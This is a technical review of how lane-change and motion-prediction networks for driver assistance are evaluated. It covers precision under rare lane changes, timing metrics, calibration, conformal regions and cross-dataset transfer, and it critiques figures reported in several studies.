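Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is 265 out of 300, or 88%. It treats all errors alike, so researchers also count misses and false alarms separately. The 25 lane changes that the network took for lane keeping are misses, and the 5 lane keepers that it took for lane changers are false alarms. In the other 5 errors, the direction is wrong. Mozaffari and colleagues count each of these twice, because the network missed the real lane change and also raised an alarm about one that never came. By this rule, the example has 170 hits,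 30 misses and 10 false alarms, which give the usual measures:

- **Recall** is the share of real lane changes that the network predicted correctly: 170 / (170 + 30), or 85%.
- **Precision** is the share of predicted lane changes that were right: 170 / (170 + 10), or 94%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of lane-keeping samples that set off an alarm: 5 out of 100, or 5%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.89 in the example, and it is low if either of the two is low.
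- **Macro F1** is the average of the F1 scores of the three classes, each calculated on its own. They are 0.86 for keeping the lane, 0.90 for left and 0.89 for right, so macro F1 is 0.88.

All of these depend on the threshold at which the network raises an alarm. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen lane-change sample a higher lane-change probability than a randomly chosen lane-keeping sample. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

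In *Teaching Vehicles to Anticipate*, Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues (2019) predicted manoeuvres up to 5 seconds ahead with an AUC above 0.92 for every class. Their data came from more than 30,000 km of motorway driving by test cars, mostly around Stuttgart. The cars recorded their own lane changes, so the vehicle being predicted never went out of sensor range. The team used only inputs that an outside observer could measure, which excluded the steering-wheel angle.

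### When lane changes are rare

The example has twice as many lane changes as lane-keeping samples. Suppose instead that 1% of moments on the road precede a lane change. Of 10,000 moments, 100 do and 9,900 don't. With the same 85% recall and 5% false-positive rate, the network catches 85 lane changes and raises 495 false alarms. Only 85 of its 580 alarms are right, so its precision is 15%. Its F1 on lane changes drops from 0.89 to 0.25, although the network itself is the same. In general,

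precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

where the share is the fraction of moments that precede a lane change. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. For nine in ten, it would have to fall to about 0.1%.

A balanced test set understates the share of alarms that would be false in real traffic because it contains relatively few lane-keeping samples. Mozaffari and colleagues tested on roughly equal numbers of the three classes. Their accuracy of 83%, with precision and recall both at 85%, implies that the network raised an alarm on about a fifth of the lane-keeping samples. In highD, about 4% of driving time falls within the 5.2 seconds before a lane change, so only about one alarm in seven would be right in that traffic. False alarms tend to occur in consecutive samples, so the assisted car would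 brake needlessly less often than the number of false alarms suggests.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on the mix of classes, so a reader who has both can calculate the precision for any road's mix. Precision, F1 or accuracy alone isn't enough to do this. The AUC doesn't depend on the mix either, so it doesn't show how much precision drops when lane changes are rare. It also covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but when only 1% of examples are lane changes, a system can use only rates up to about 1%. That range adds at most 0.01 to the AUC, so two networks with an AUC of 0.92 could perform very differently in a car.

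Macro F1 is better than accuracy on unbalanced data, but it still depends on the mix of classes because it includes precision. Shi, Lin and colleagues had lane-keeping, left-change and right-change samples in a ratio of about 29:1:1 in their highD data, even after steps to reduce the imbalance. Lane changes made up about 6% of these samples, roughly three times their share of real driving time at a three-second horizon.

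### How early and how steadily

A single recall figure doesn't show when the misses happen. Suppose the lane-change samples are spread evenly over the five seconds before the crossing. Network A catches 97% of those in the last two seconds and 77% of the earlier ones, while network B catches 85% throughout. Both have a recall of 85%, but network B misses about one in seven samples in the last two seconds, when the assisted car has the least time to brake. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore plot recall against the time to lane change.

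*Predicting Vehicle Behaviors Over An Extended Horizon Using Behavior Interaction Network* (2019) uses fixed time limits instead. It treats a miss as a critical error if the lane change is less than 1.5 seconds away. A false alarm is critical if the lane change is more than 5.5 seconds away, because an alarm that early only causes disturbance.

Researchers also measure how early the network predicts the correct class. The first prediction time runs from the first correct prediction to the crossing. The robust prediction time runs from the point after which every prediction is correct to the crossing. For the network of Mozaffari and colleagues, these times averaged 4.75 and 3.96 seconds, so its predictions became consistently correct about 0.8 seconds after the first correct one, on average.

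A car's controller usually reacts to the first prediction of a lane change, as *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) points out, so if the prediction then comes and goes, the assisted car alternately slows down and speeds up. The paper therefore scores each lane change as one event, by the prediction's delay, the share of the manoeuvre that the predictions cover, the number of separate predictions, and whether the network missed the lane change altogether. A prediction that starts on time, stops, and starts again might cover only 20% of the manoeuvre. There is no delay and the lane change isn't missed, but the count of two predictions shows the interruption. The paper also scored one person's labels against another's, and recall ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, so even people don't agree perfectly on when a vehicle is changing lanes.

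Some definitions of a correct prediction are too generous. *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* (2020) describes an earlier rule that counted any alarm as correct if the vehicle changed lanes within the next 8 seconds, even if the network had withdrawn the alarm before then. The paper's own rule counts a lane change as correctly predicted only if every prediction is positive from a set time before the lane change until it happens.

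### Current scores by horizon

Byun and Kong tested their method, DNC-IMM, on highD at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds before the crossing. The method runs three models of the target vehicle's motion side by side: one for keeping the lane, one for moving left and one for moving right. Each is a Kalman filter, which predicts the vehicle's next position and speed and then corrects those estimates with the new measurement. The model whose predictions best fit the measurements gains probability.

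With fixed settings, this older technique mostly predicted "keep lane", and its macro F1 averaged only 0.51. Byun and Kong added a small neural network that takes in the target vehicle's motion and the gaps to surrounding vehicles. It adjusts how easily probability moves between the three motion models and how well each model is judged to fit the measurements. The average rose to 0.91 with the first adjustment alone, 0.93 with the second alone and 0.94 with both. The predicted class always comes from the motion models, so an engineer can trace why the probability moved.

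The network's input includes a marker for the horizon being tested. A car using the method would therefore have to run it once for each horizon and combine the predictions. Byun and Kong did not test this.

The table compares macro F1 scores. The first three rows come from Byun and Kong. The others are averages of the class scores in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, a July 2026 study of a network called DSiGAT.

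| Method | Data | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC-IMM | highD | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.880 |
| Shi, Lin and colleagues | highD | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.879 |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | highD | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.863 |
| DSiGAT | highD | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.918 |
| DSiGAT | NGSIM, I-80 | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.900 |
| DSiGAT | NGSIM, US-101 | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.920 |

The top three methods score nearly the same, and the multi-task network from 2021 is less than 0.02 behind the best at every horizon. Even that small gap is uncertain. Shi, Lin and colleagues reported 0.936 at one second in their own paper, but Byun and Kong list 0.980 for them and don't explain how they obtained their rivals' scores. That 0.044 difference, for what appears to be the same method, is larger than any gap between the first three rows.

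Macro F1 also overstates how well a model predicts lane changes, because it averages in the "keep lane" class, which is easy to predict. In the highD tests of Shi, Xie and colleagues, F1 for left and right changes was 0.92 at one second but only 0.83 and 0.84 at three seconds. Averaging the three-second scores with a near-perfect score for keeping the lane gives a macro F1 of about 0.89. DNC-IMM's macro F1 of 0.88 at three seconds may therefore reflect an F1 of only about 0.83 on lane changes.

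DSiGAT covers up to six neighbouring vehicles at once. It treats each vehicle as a node in a network and links vehicles within 100 metres of each other in the same or adjacent lanes. Each link carries the gap, the relative speed and an estimate of the time to collision. The model takes three seconds of history as input.

The figures reported as DSiGAT's accuracy on NGSIM, 90.1% on I-80 and 91.0% on US-101, seem to be macro F1 rather than accuracy. Both match the average of the three classes' F1 scores to two decimal places. Accuracy is a weighted average of the three classes' recalls, so it can't be lower than the lowest recall, but the I-80 figure is below the lowest recall there, 90.2%.

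An easier test may also partly explain DSiGAT's higher scores at three seconds. The researchers took their lane-keeping scenes only from stretches at least 5 seconds away from any lane change, which excludes many of the borderline cases. Most of the remaining errors were between changing lanes and staying. In the published failures, the network predicted a lane change when a vehicle drifted slightly sideways but then kept its lane.

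The team also added random errors to the test inputs on I-80. With a typical error of 0.1 (10 centimetres in position, 0.1 m/s in speed and 0.1 m/s² in acceleration), macro F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.87. With a typical error of 0.5, it fell to 0.68, and the F1 for right changes fell from 0.87 to 0.62. DSiGAT is also slow, taking 168 milliseconds per scene on a data-centre graphics processor, or about six predictions a second, not counting input preparation.

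### Is the speed prediction better than none?

Researchers usually score a speed with the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For predicted step k it is

RMSE of step k = √( (1/n) × Σ (vᵢₖ − uᵢₖ)² )

where vᵢₖ is the true speed in sample i, uᵢₖ is the predicted speed and n is the number of samples. The result is in metres per second. Each step needs its own figure, because an average over all the steps can hide a poor first one.

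A speed error means little without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline predicts that the speed stays the same. If a car accelerates steadily at 0.3 m/s², this baseline is wrong by 0.15 m/s after half a second and by 0.75 m/s after 2.5 seconds. A network can hardly do better at half a second, since a position error of one centimetre in NGSIM produces a speed error of 0.07 m/s. A network with an RMSE of 0.14 m/s at half a second and 0.5 m/s at 2.5 seconds improves on the baseline by 7% and 33%, respectively.

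Yuan and colleagues' best network predicted speeds over the next two seconds with an average error of 0.39 m/s. The constant-speed baseline would have a similar error in traffic where cars typically speed up or slow down at about 0.4 m/s².

A weak baseline also exaggerates a model's advantage. In the DSiGAT study, the baseline for position assumes that each vehicle keeps its current velocity. Its errors on highD were 1.12, 2.23, 3.45 and 4.67 metres after one, two, three and four seconds. The error roughly doubled whenever the time doubled, as if the baseline had started with a speed that was wrong by about 1.1 m/s. A steady acceleration would have quadrupled it, because the error would be ½ × acceleration × time². DSiGAT's own errors were 0.16 metres after one second and 1.33 after four, but its lead over a baseline with the right starting speed would probably be smaller.

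The recorded driver holds a steady speed most of the time, so a network that copies the current speed as its speed command for the assisted car will have a small RMSE but never start to brake. Engineers should also calculate the error for only the moments when the recorded speed changes, for example when the driver brakes harder than 1 m/s².

### Calibrated probabilities

A controller that slows down at a 40% lane-change probability relies on that number being right. A network is well calibrated if vehicles with a stated probability of 40% really do change lanes in about 40% of cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from this. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten, by their stated probability. In each bin, they compare the average stated probability with the observed frequency. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of samples in each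 bin:

ECE = Σ (samples in bin / all samples) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|

Suppose 100 lane-change predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with an average probability of 10%, and 6 of those vehicles (10%) change lanes, so there is no gap. The second holds 40 predictions with an average of 90%, but only 28 vehicles (70%) change lanes, a gap of 0.2. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

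A low ECE doesn't make a network useful. On a road where 1% of moments precede a lane change, a program that gives every vehicle a 1% probability has an ECE of zero, but it can't tell which vehicles are about to change lanes. Because the ECE is an average, it can also be low when one bin has a large gap, and a gap matters most in the bin around the controller's threshold.

Temperature scaling is a common fix. Engineers divide the network's raw scores by a number T before the softmax step, choosing the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out data. With T = 2, the 67%, 24% and 9% of the earlier softmax example become 51%, 31% and 19%, which makes an overconfident network less confident. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does the accuracy. Kılınç and colleagues cite a motion-prediction study in which temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.043 to 0.038.

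T scales all the scores by the same factor, so it can't properly correct for training on too many lane changes. That correction has to lower the lane-change scores relative to "keep lane", as in the earlier example where 80% became about 8%.

### A filter against flips and gaps in the data

Kılınç and colleagues built their forecaster as a recursive Bayesian filter. At every video frame, it starts from the previous probabilities and allows for a small chance that the driver's intention has changed. It then multiplies each probability by how well the new observation fits that class and rescales the results to add up to one.

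Suppose the last probabilities were 90% for keeping the lane, 8% for a left change and 2% for a right change. The vehicle now drifts slightly to the left. This drift is four times as likely before a left change as in lane keeping, and half as likely before a right change as in lane keeping. If we ignore changes of intention, the new probabilities are 73%, 26% and 1%. If the next frame shows the same drift, they become 41%, 59% and under 1%, so the prediction switches to a left change only after the second frame. The filter counts each frame as new evidence, even though frames 0.04 seconds apart are almost identical. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption holds only approximately, and it may make the filter's probabilities too extreme.

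They tried two ways to measure the fit. One describes the typical observations for each class with three bell curves. The other uses gradient boosting, which adds up the scores of many small decision trees. The input is 16 numbers: the vehicle's speed and acceleration along and across the road, and the gaps and relative speeds to six surrounding vehicles. The team trained on 70% of the highD vehicles and, unless stated otherwise, tested with a four-second horizon.

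The trees had a balanced accuracy (the average recall of the three classes) of 94.5%, against 89.8% for the bell curves. They were also right more often than the transformer of De Cristofaro and colleagues (98.6% against 96.7% of the time at three seconds, and 89.2% against 83.9% at six), though the two teams drew their test samples separately. The trees trained in under two seconds on a laptop and needed 0.02 milliseconds per frame.

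The flip rate is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted class changes. The filter with trees had about a third fewer flips than trees that received the last 0.4 seconds of data all at once, with similar accuracy. A longer memory reduced flips further and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Kılınç and colleagues also measured how early the alarms came. They set the threshold so that 5% of the lane-keeping vehicles triggered an alarm at some point while in view. The filter gave little advantage when a single alarm was enough, but when the alarm had to continue until the crossing, the filter caught more lane changes at lead times of up to about three seconds.

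That 5% is a share of vehicles, not of moments. The highD data contain about one lane change for every ten vehicles. If the network caught 85% of the lane changes, 100 vehicles would produce about 8.5 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones, a precision of 65%. When the 5% was a share of moments, the precision was 15%.

**Missing observations.** A car's sensors often lose sight of a vehicle behind a truck. The team imitated this by hiding surrounding vehicles at random, in some tests for about a second at a time. The table shows the balanced accuracy.

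| Method | None hidden | 40% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, keeping the last known value | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Trees, treating a hidden vehicle as absent | 94.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Bell curves, leaving out what is missing | 89.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Bell curves, own motion only | 91.0% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Keeping a hidden vehicle's last known value worked best. Treating the vehicle as absent is worse because the network can't tell an empty gap from an unseen car. The bell curves improved when data went missing, since they cope badly with many inputs. The small losses mainly show that the forecaster relies on the target vehicle's own motion, which the team left intact in most tests, and not that it can reconstruct the hidden traffic. When the team hid that motion too, the balanced accuracy of the bell curves dropped to about 65% with a short memory but recovered to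 about 85% with a memory of 3.2 seconds or more.

The team calibrated the probabilities on held-out data with three methods. Isotonic regression replaces each probability with a value from a rising step function fitted to the observed frequencies. Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with three parameters. The Venn–ABERS method gives a lower and an upper probability, and a wide gap between them means the prediction is uncertain.

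| Correction | ECE, bell curves | ECE, trees | Balanced accuracy, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.093 | 0.056 | 94.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.036 | 0.022 | 95.0% |
| Beta calibration | 0.054 | 0.031 | 94.9% |
| Venn–ABERS | 0.041 | 0.034 | 95.2% |

All three corrections helped, and none reduced the trees' accuracy. Before correction, when the trees gave a vehicle a 20% to 40% probability of changing lanes, it did so much more often than predicted. A controller with a threshold of 40% would have reacted too late to those vehicles.

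The ranking of the three methods is uncertain because the team averaged over three test samples of only about 480 moments each. In a bin of 48 moments with a true frequency of 50%, the observed frequency is typically off by about 7 percentage points by chance.

A more serious limit is that the low ECE was measured on a test set in which two thirds of the moments preceded a lane change. Before using these probabilities in a car, engineers would have to correct them for the real share of lane changes and measure the ECE again on continuous driving.

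### Regions with a coverage guarantee

A planner needs a range that will contain the true position or speed, say, 95% of the time. Conformal prediction can turn the output of any forecaster into such a range. Engineers score how wrong the network's predictions were on calibration scenes it did not train on, then find the score that 95% of those scenes don't exceed. The range for a new prediction includes every position or speed whose score would be no higher than that.

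Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, applied the method to positions up to 5 seconds ahead on highD. Their network predicts a vehicle's acceleration and turning rate, with a spread for each, and a physical model turns these into a path. Chugh and Dorn drew many random values from these spreads and calculated a path for each. They also trained several copies of the network, because disagreement between them is a sign of situations that the training data cover poorly. Together, the paths give a predicted spread of positions, and the conformal score is the position error relative to that spread.

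The calibration set had 685 scenes. The rule takes the score at rank (685 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, which is the 652nd smallest. This calculation was repeated for each future time step, because errors grow with the horizon. On 2,747 test scenes, the regions from the version with several copies of the network contained the true position 95.4% of the time. Another version needed less computation because it used one network and randomly switched off some of its units. It reached 95.7%, but the several-copies version's regions were about a fifth narrower. Both coverage and width are needed to judge the regions, because a region covering the whole motorway would always contain the true position but would be useless.

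However poor the network is, coverage is guaranteed to average at least 95% if the calibration and new scenes are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same source and their order carries no information. Successive frames of one vehicle's track break this condition. For the same reason, Kılınç and colleagues say the formal guarantee of the Venn–ABERS method doesn't apply to their data.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all scenes. If 5% of the scenes are lane changes, the regions could contain the true position in 97% of the other scenes but only 57% of the lane changes, and still average 95%. Calibrating the lane changes separately would give them their own guarantee, but only about 34 of the 685 scenes would be lane changes. The rule would then pick the largest of those 34 scores, so one unusual scene would determine the size of every lane-change region.

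The predicted spread is also only a weak guide to which forecasts will be wrong, as its correlation with the actual error was 0.33. The 95% figure applies to each time step separately, so the chance that a vehicle stays inside the regions for all five seconds can be lower.

Chugh and Dorn took their calibration and test scenes from the same dataset, which makes the assumption plausible for their test. Rain, another country's motorways, or drivers who react to the assisted car's braking would break it, and the regions' coverage would then no longer be guaranteed.

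## Testing on other roads, other drivers and limited sensors

Most of the scores so far come from networks trained and tested on the same dataset, usually drone footage of German motorways in good weather. A car with driver assistance will meet other roads and drivers, and can observe them only with its own sensors. Researchers can use existing recordings to partly test how well networks predict on different roads, with different drivers and with limited sensor data.

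### How to test on another place

Researchers train a network on dataset A and test it on dataset B without retraining it. A poor score on B may only mean that the traffic there is harder to predict, so they also train a network of the same design on B and test it on held-out data from B. The difference between the two scores on B is the performance lost by training on A instead of B. They then train a third network on both datasets to see whether mixed data can remove that loss.

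The datasets need the same units, frame rate, labelling rule and prediction horizon. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) compares 24 datasets, including highD and both NGSIM motorways, and cuts every horizon to 3 seconds because some of the datasets go no further.

Standardising can also make the test misleading. Suppose the speeds in A average 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 5 m/s. A car doing 15 m/s in dense traffic in B then has a standardised speed of −3, a value the network has hardly ever received. If the researchers recalculate the average on B, the same car may get an ordinary 0, which hides the problem. The test should keep the average and standard deviation from A, because when a car crosses a border, the average speed on the other side isn't available in advance.

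### Germany and Hong Kong

De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) ran the full set of comparisons in *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations*. Their German data come from exiD, which has 16 hours of drone footage from seven motorway sites with entries and exits. Their Hong Kong data cover 13.8 hours at five sites. Both datasets come from the same provider as highD. A small transformer received one second of the target vehicle's positions and its distances to up to eight surrounding vehicles, and predicted whether the vehicle would change lanes within four seconds. Half of the samples were lane keeping, so always predicting "keep lane" would be right 50% of the time.

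The team first had to make the Hong Kong and German data comparable. Traffic in Hong Kong keeps to the left, so they mirrored it, which assumes that drivers there behave as German drivers do, with left and right swapped. They measured positions along and across the road so that a bend wouldn't look like a lane change, and they left out curves with a radius under a kilometre and vehicles on the ramps themselves. The table shows the accuracies.

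| Tested on | Trained on Germany | Trained on Hong Kong | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85.44% | 81.96% | 86.29% |
| Hong Kong | 71.94% | 75.63% | 75.95% |

The paper's abstract compares the German network's score of 85.44% on German data with its 71.94% on Hong Kong data, a drop of 13.5 points. The move accounts for 3.7 points of that drop, because even the network trained in Hong Kong scored only 75.63% on the Hong Kong data. The other 9.8 points reflect how much harder the Hong Kong data were for this design, which the team had originally tuned on German traffic. In the other direction, the move lowered the score by 3.5 points.

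Training on both datasets removed the drop in performance in both places. The abstract gives 86.84% as the best result of joint training, but in the paper's tables that score comes from a network trained only on German data and tested on a subset of it. The joint network's best score was 86.29%.

That subset came from a check on whether speed explained the drop in performance. German lane changers drove faster on average, so the team repeated the test using only samples between 20 and 30 m/s (72 to 108 km/h), where the two sets of speeds overlap. Within this range, the Hong Kong network trailed the German one by 7.4 points on German roads, but the German network trailed by only 0.8 in Hong Kong. The team concludes that speed doesn't explain the drop. The German result supports this, but the Hong Kong result doesn't, and without repeated training runs it is hard to say how much of either result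 is due to chance.

Scores for networks tested on the same dataset they were trained on may also be too high if the team split the samples at random, as in its earlier study of highD. The resulting data leakage would raise only those scores, so the true drop from testing on another dataset could be smaller than 3.5 points.

### When the ranking changes

Speed forecasts can lose much more accuracy. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) trained several networks on highD to forecast the motion of vehicles following one another in a line, then tested them on NGSIM with everything unchanged, including the scaling. The network with the lowest speed error on highD, an LSTM, had average errors of 3.3 and 3.7 m/s on the two Californian motorways. The paper's own network, which builds physical constraints into the training, had an average error of 1.3 m/s on both. Choosing the network with the lowest highD error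 would therefore have given up to nearly three times the error on these slower, denser roads.

Training on a small amount of local data can remove much of the error a model makes on unfamiliar roads. In *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026), a network trained on NGSIM predicted positions on a Chinese merging section with an average error of 4.12 metres over the first second and 10.78 metres over three seconds. After eight more training passes through data on about 729 vehicles from a different Chinese site, the errors fell to 0.87 and 2.52 metres. But the original one-second error is suspiciously large, because even a constant-speed forecast would be only half a metre off after one second for a car accelerating at 1 m/s². The original network probably failed because of the new site's coordinates or speeds, rather than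 any difference in how Chinese drivers behave.

Results can also depend on which road is used for training and which for testing. *NOVA* (2026), which searches for readable formulas instead of training a neural network, tested lane-change formulas from each of the two NGSIM motorways on the other. The I-80 formula recognised 87% of right lane changes on US-101, but the US-101 formula recognised only 49% on I-80. The I-80 formula also had a higher balanced accuracy on US-101 (74.2%) than on I-80 (67.4%). *NOVA* attributes this to a different mix of classes, but the mix doesn't affect balanced accuracy. More likely, the drivers in the I-80 test were harder to predict. Without a formula trained and tested on US-101 alone, it is unclear whether 74.2% is good for that road.

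### Entries and exits

On a straight motorway, most lane changes are optional, and a slow vehicle ahead often explains them. Near an entry, a driver has to leave the acceleration lane before it ends, regardless of the gaps in traffic. Near an exit, a driver may cross two lanes to follow a route that outside observers don't know.

Shi, Xie and colleagues trained on four highD sites and tested on the other two, then trained on four exiD sites and tested on the other three. The test sites were new to each network, but they were the same kind of road as the training sites and in the same country. The table gives the macro F1 scores, with the prediction horizon measured from the start of the drift.

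| Model | highD, 1 s | highD, 3 s | exiD, 1 s | exiD, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on raw tracks | 0.929 | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.652 |
| LSTM on raw tracks | 0.916 | 0.843 | 0.770 | 0.688 |
| Decision trees, current values | 0.936 | 0.876 | 0.900 | 0.782 |
| Decision trees, trends | 0.943 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.821 |
| Trees, trends and LSTM features | 0.951 | 0.887 | 0.939 | 0.853 |

At three seconds, the scores of the best and worst models differ by 0.06 on highD and 0.20 on exiD, so straight roads are a poor test for choosing between designs. The gap would probably be even wider if both datasets had the same mix of classes, because lane changes are more common in the exiD samples, which makes high precision easier to reach.

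The study's main idea is to use trends as inputs. Suppose a gap of 40 metres in the left lane is shrinking by 5 metres per second, and a driver needs at least 25 metres. The gap will stay large enough for three seconds, so if the lane change takes four, the driver is unlikely to begin it. A network that receives only the current gap would have to infer this from raw tracks. Replacing current values with trends raised the trees' score by less than 0.01 on highD, but by 0.04 on exiD at three seconds. Removing the group of inputs that compares how long the gap will last with the time needed for the manoeuvre lowered the full model's score the most on exiD, from 0.853 to 0.826.

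Abouras and Elias (2026), in *From Observation to Prediction*, found a similar difference with a two-layer LSTM and balanced classes. They trained and tested one network on highD and another on the ramp areas of exiD.

| Prediction horizon | Straight motorway | Ramp areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 97.8% | 82.8% |
| 2 s | 98.4% | 82.3% |
| 3 s | 97.4% | 78.1% |
| 4 s | 94.6% | 76.9% |

They also predicted separately whether a vehicle would change lanes and in which direction. On the straight motorway, the predicted direction was right 99.5% of the time even four seconds ahead. On the ramps, it was right 96.7% of the time one second ahead and 82.2% four seconds ahead. If the direction is wrong, the assisted car could prepare for a vehicle on the wrong side.

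The absolute numbers deserve some caution. The network received relative speeds without a sign, so a car closing in at 5 m/s looked the same as one falling back at 5 m/s. The table of class sizes lists identical counts for keeping the lane and changing right at two of the four horizons, which suggests an error in the table or the labels. The network also took about a second to predict, which makes the one-second forecast useless, as Abouras and Elias acknowledge. A network with 276,000 weights should be far faster, so the delay probably comes from how they ran it.

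### What a car's own sensors miss

A drone films from above, so vehicles don't hide one another, but a car's sensors view traffic along the road. If the target vehicle is a truck, it may hide the slow car ahead that is causing it to change lanes. Forecasts made before a vehicle starts drifting toward the next lane depend on this kind of information.

A sensor's range and viewing angle also limit which cars it can detect. Nejadhossein Qasemabadi, Mozaffari and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Model for Driver Lane Change Prediction*, assume that ordinary adaptive cruise control sensors reach about 150 metres and cover an angle of about 20 degrees. At that angle, the view is 10.6 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres, or about three lanes, but only 3.5 metres wide at 10 metres. A car about to cut in from just ahead in the next lane would be mostly outside the view.

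The team tested the network with two sets of inputs. With ordinary cruise control, it received the positions and speeds of the three vehicles ahead, one in each lane. With data shared by radio between vehicles, it also received accelerations and data on the vehicles behind and alongside. Accuracy was 59.15% in the first case and 92.43% in the second. The first figure is barely better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes of similar size, and the network identified only 28% of the lane changes in that case.

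| Surrounding vehicles in the input | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three ahead | 59.2% | 28.4% |
| Three ahead, two alongside | 62.9% | 34.8% |
| Three behind | 92.3% | 87.7% |
| All eight | 92.4% | 88.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from including the vehicles behind, while accelerations added only 1.5 points. Any car that checks for approaching traffic before an assisted lane change already detects the vehicles behind with its own sensors, without radio. The study therefore shows the value of detecting those vehicles more than the value of sharing data.

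This test is weak evidence about real sensors. All the data came from highD, and the team imitated a limited view by deleting inputs, so the remaining inputs were as accurate as the drone's. The network predicted lane changes by the assisted car's own driver, not by nearby cars. Its input also ran up to the frame in which the car's lane number changed. At that frame highD relabels the neighbours, so the car ahead may become the car ahead on the left, for example. A network that receives this frame can detect the relabelling instead of predicting the lane change.

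*Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) adds the noise that the earlier study left out. The researchers degraded the recordings given to DeMo++, one of the ten best models on a public ranking for path prediction. The recordings come from a fleet of cars in six American cities and were cleaned up afterwards by software. The researchers treated any object within 110 metres as visible unless something blocked the view. Beyond that, the chance of detecting it fell steadily to zero at 200 metres. They added a small error to the positions of visible objects, which grew with distance and was 10 centimetres at 100 metres. For hidden or distant objects, the assisted car relied on positions received by radio, with a typical error of 0.1 to 2 metres, in line with satellite positioning.

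DeMo++ outputs six possible paths for the next six seconds. The table shows the distance between the predicted and true endpoints, both for the path given the highest probability and for the best of the six. A miss means that even the best path ended more than 2 metres from the true endpoint.

| Error in received positions | Most probable path | Best of six | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean data | 3.70 m | 1.12 m | 12% |
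| 0.1 m | 4.48 m | 1.48 m | 18% |
| 0.5 m | 5.44 m | 1.86 m | 23% |
| 1.0 m | 6.73 m | 2.43 m | 28% |
| 2.0 m | 8.78 m | 3.29 m | 32% |

Even the lowest noise level raised endpoint errors by 20% to 30%. At the highest level, the average error along the best of six predicted paths grew almost fourfold, from 0.61 to 2.37 metres.

The test may exaggerate the damage, though. If each position gets a new random error ten times a second, a typical error of 1 metre makes the speed calculated from two successive positions wrong by about 14 m/s. Errors in satellite positioning drift slowly, so they shift a whole track sideways but leave the speed nearly right. Filtering the data before it reaches the network could also remove much of the random jitter, and training on noisy tracks would probably help.

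Other tests have been too easy. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, adding noise lowered lane-change scores most, because lane changes depend on small sideways movements. But the test left the lane numbers and the list of visible vehicles unchanged, although a real sensor sometimes puts a distant car in the wrong lane. Kılınç and colleagues mostly hid only the surrounding vehicles.

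### Cues that work in only one place

A network can also fail on a new road because it learned a pattern that holds only in its training data. Abouras and Elias found that the vehicle's position along the filmed stretch of road was the most influential input to their network for all three classes. Position helps predict merges at a given entry because most drivers merge at about the same point, but at another entry the same coordinate may be in the middle of a straight. Abouras and Elias divided their data 80:20 and don't report holding out any sites, so relying on position would improve the network's score on their test.

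Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, tried to measure which inputs influence a prediction. They described each highD situation with 47 variables whose values were categories, such as "moving right" for sideways speed or "critical" for the time to collision with the vehicle ahead. A learning program then arranged the variables in a graph whose arrows run from cause to effect. Experts blocked impossible arrows beforehand, such as one from a future lane change to the present traffic density.

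Using the graph, the program sets one variable to a chosen value and calculates how the predicted probability of a lane change changes as a result. It also has to account for common causes, such as traffic density. Dense traffic shortens the time to collision and may make drivers change lanes for other reasons, so a fair estimate of the effect of time to collision compares only situations with the same density. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

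| Change made in the model | Effect on lane-change probability |
|---|---|
| Sideways speed: centred → moving right | +50 |
| Sideways acceleration: neutral → strongly right | +49 |
| Time to collision ahead: moving apart fast → critical | +45 |
| Speed relative to the vehicle ahead: similar → much faster | +38 |
| Speed relative to the car alongside on the right: much faster → similar | −45 |

To check the estimates, the team replaced the real variable with a random one, and the effects dropped to almost zero. Adding an invented common cause, or using only 80% of the data, changed no effect by more than a point. These checks show that the estimates are stable, but not that the arrows in the causal graph are right, because a real hidden common cause, such as the driver's planned exit, would not be random like the invented one. The experiments also took place inside the model, so no real driver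 reacted to them.

A further test is more convincing because it measured predictions. The team counted time back from the moment just before the vehicle began to move sideways, instead of from the lane marking. The effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell from 40–60 points to 7–9. The team then trained a second model without those two inputs. In the last second before the drift, macro F1 was 78.5% with them and 78.1% without. The original model had reached 96.3% in the last second before the crossing. Much of that higher score therefore comes from recognizing a drift that has already begun, while the surrounding traffic alone supports a score of about 78% on balanced classes.

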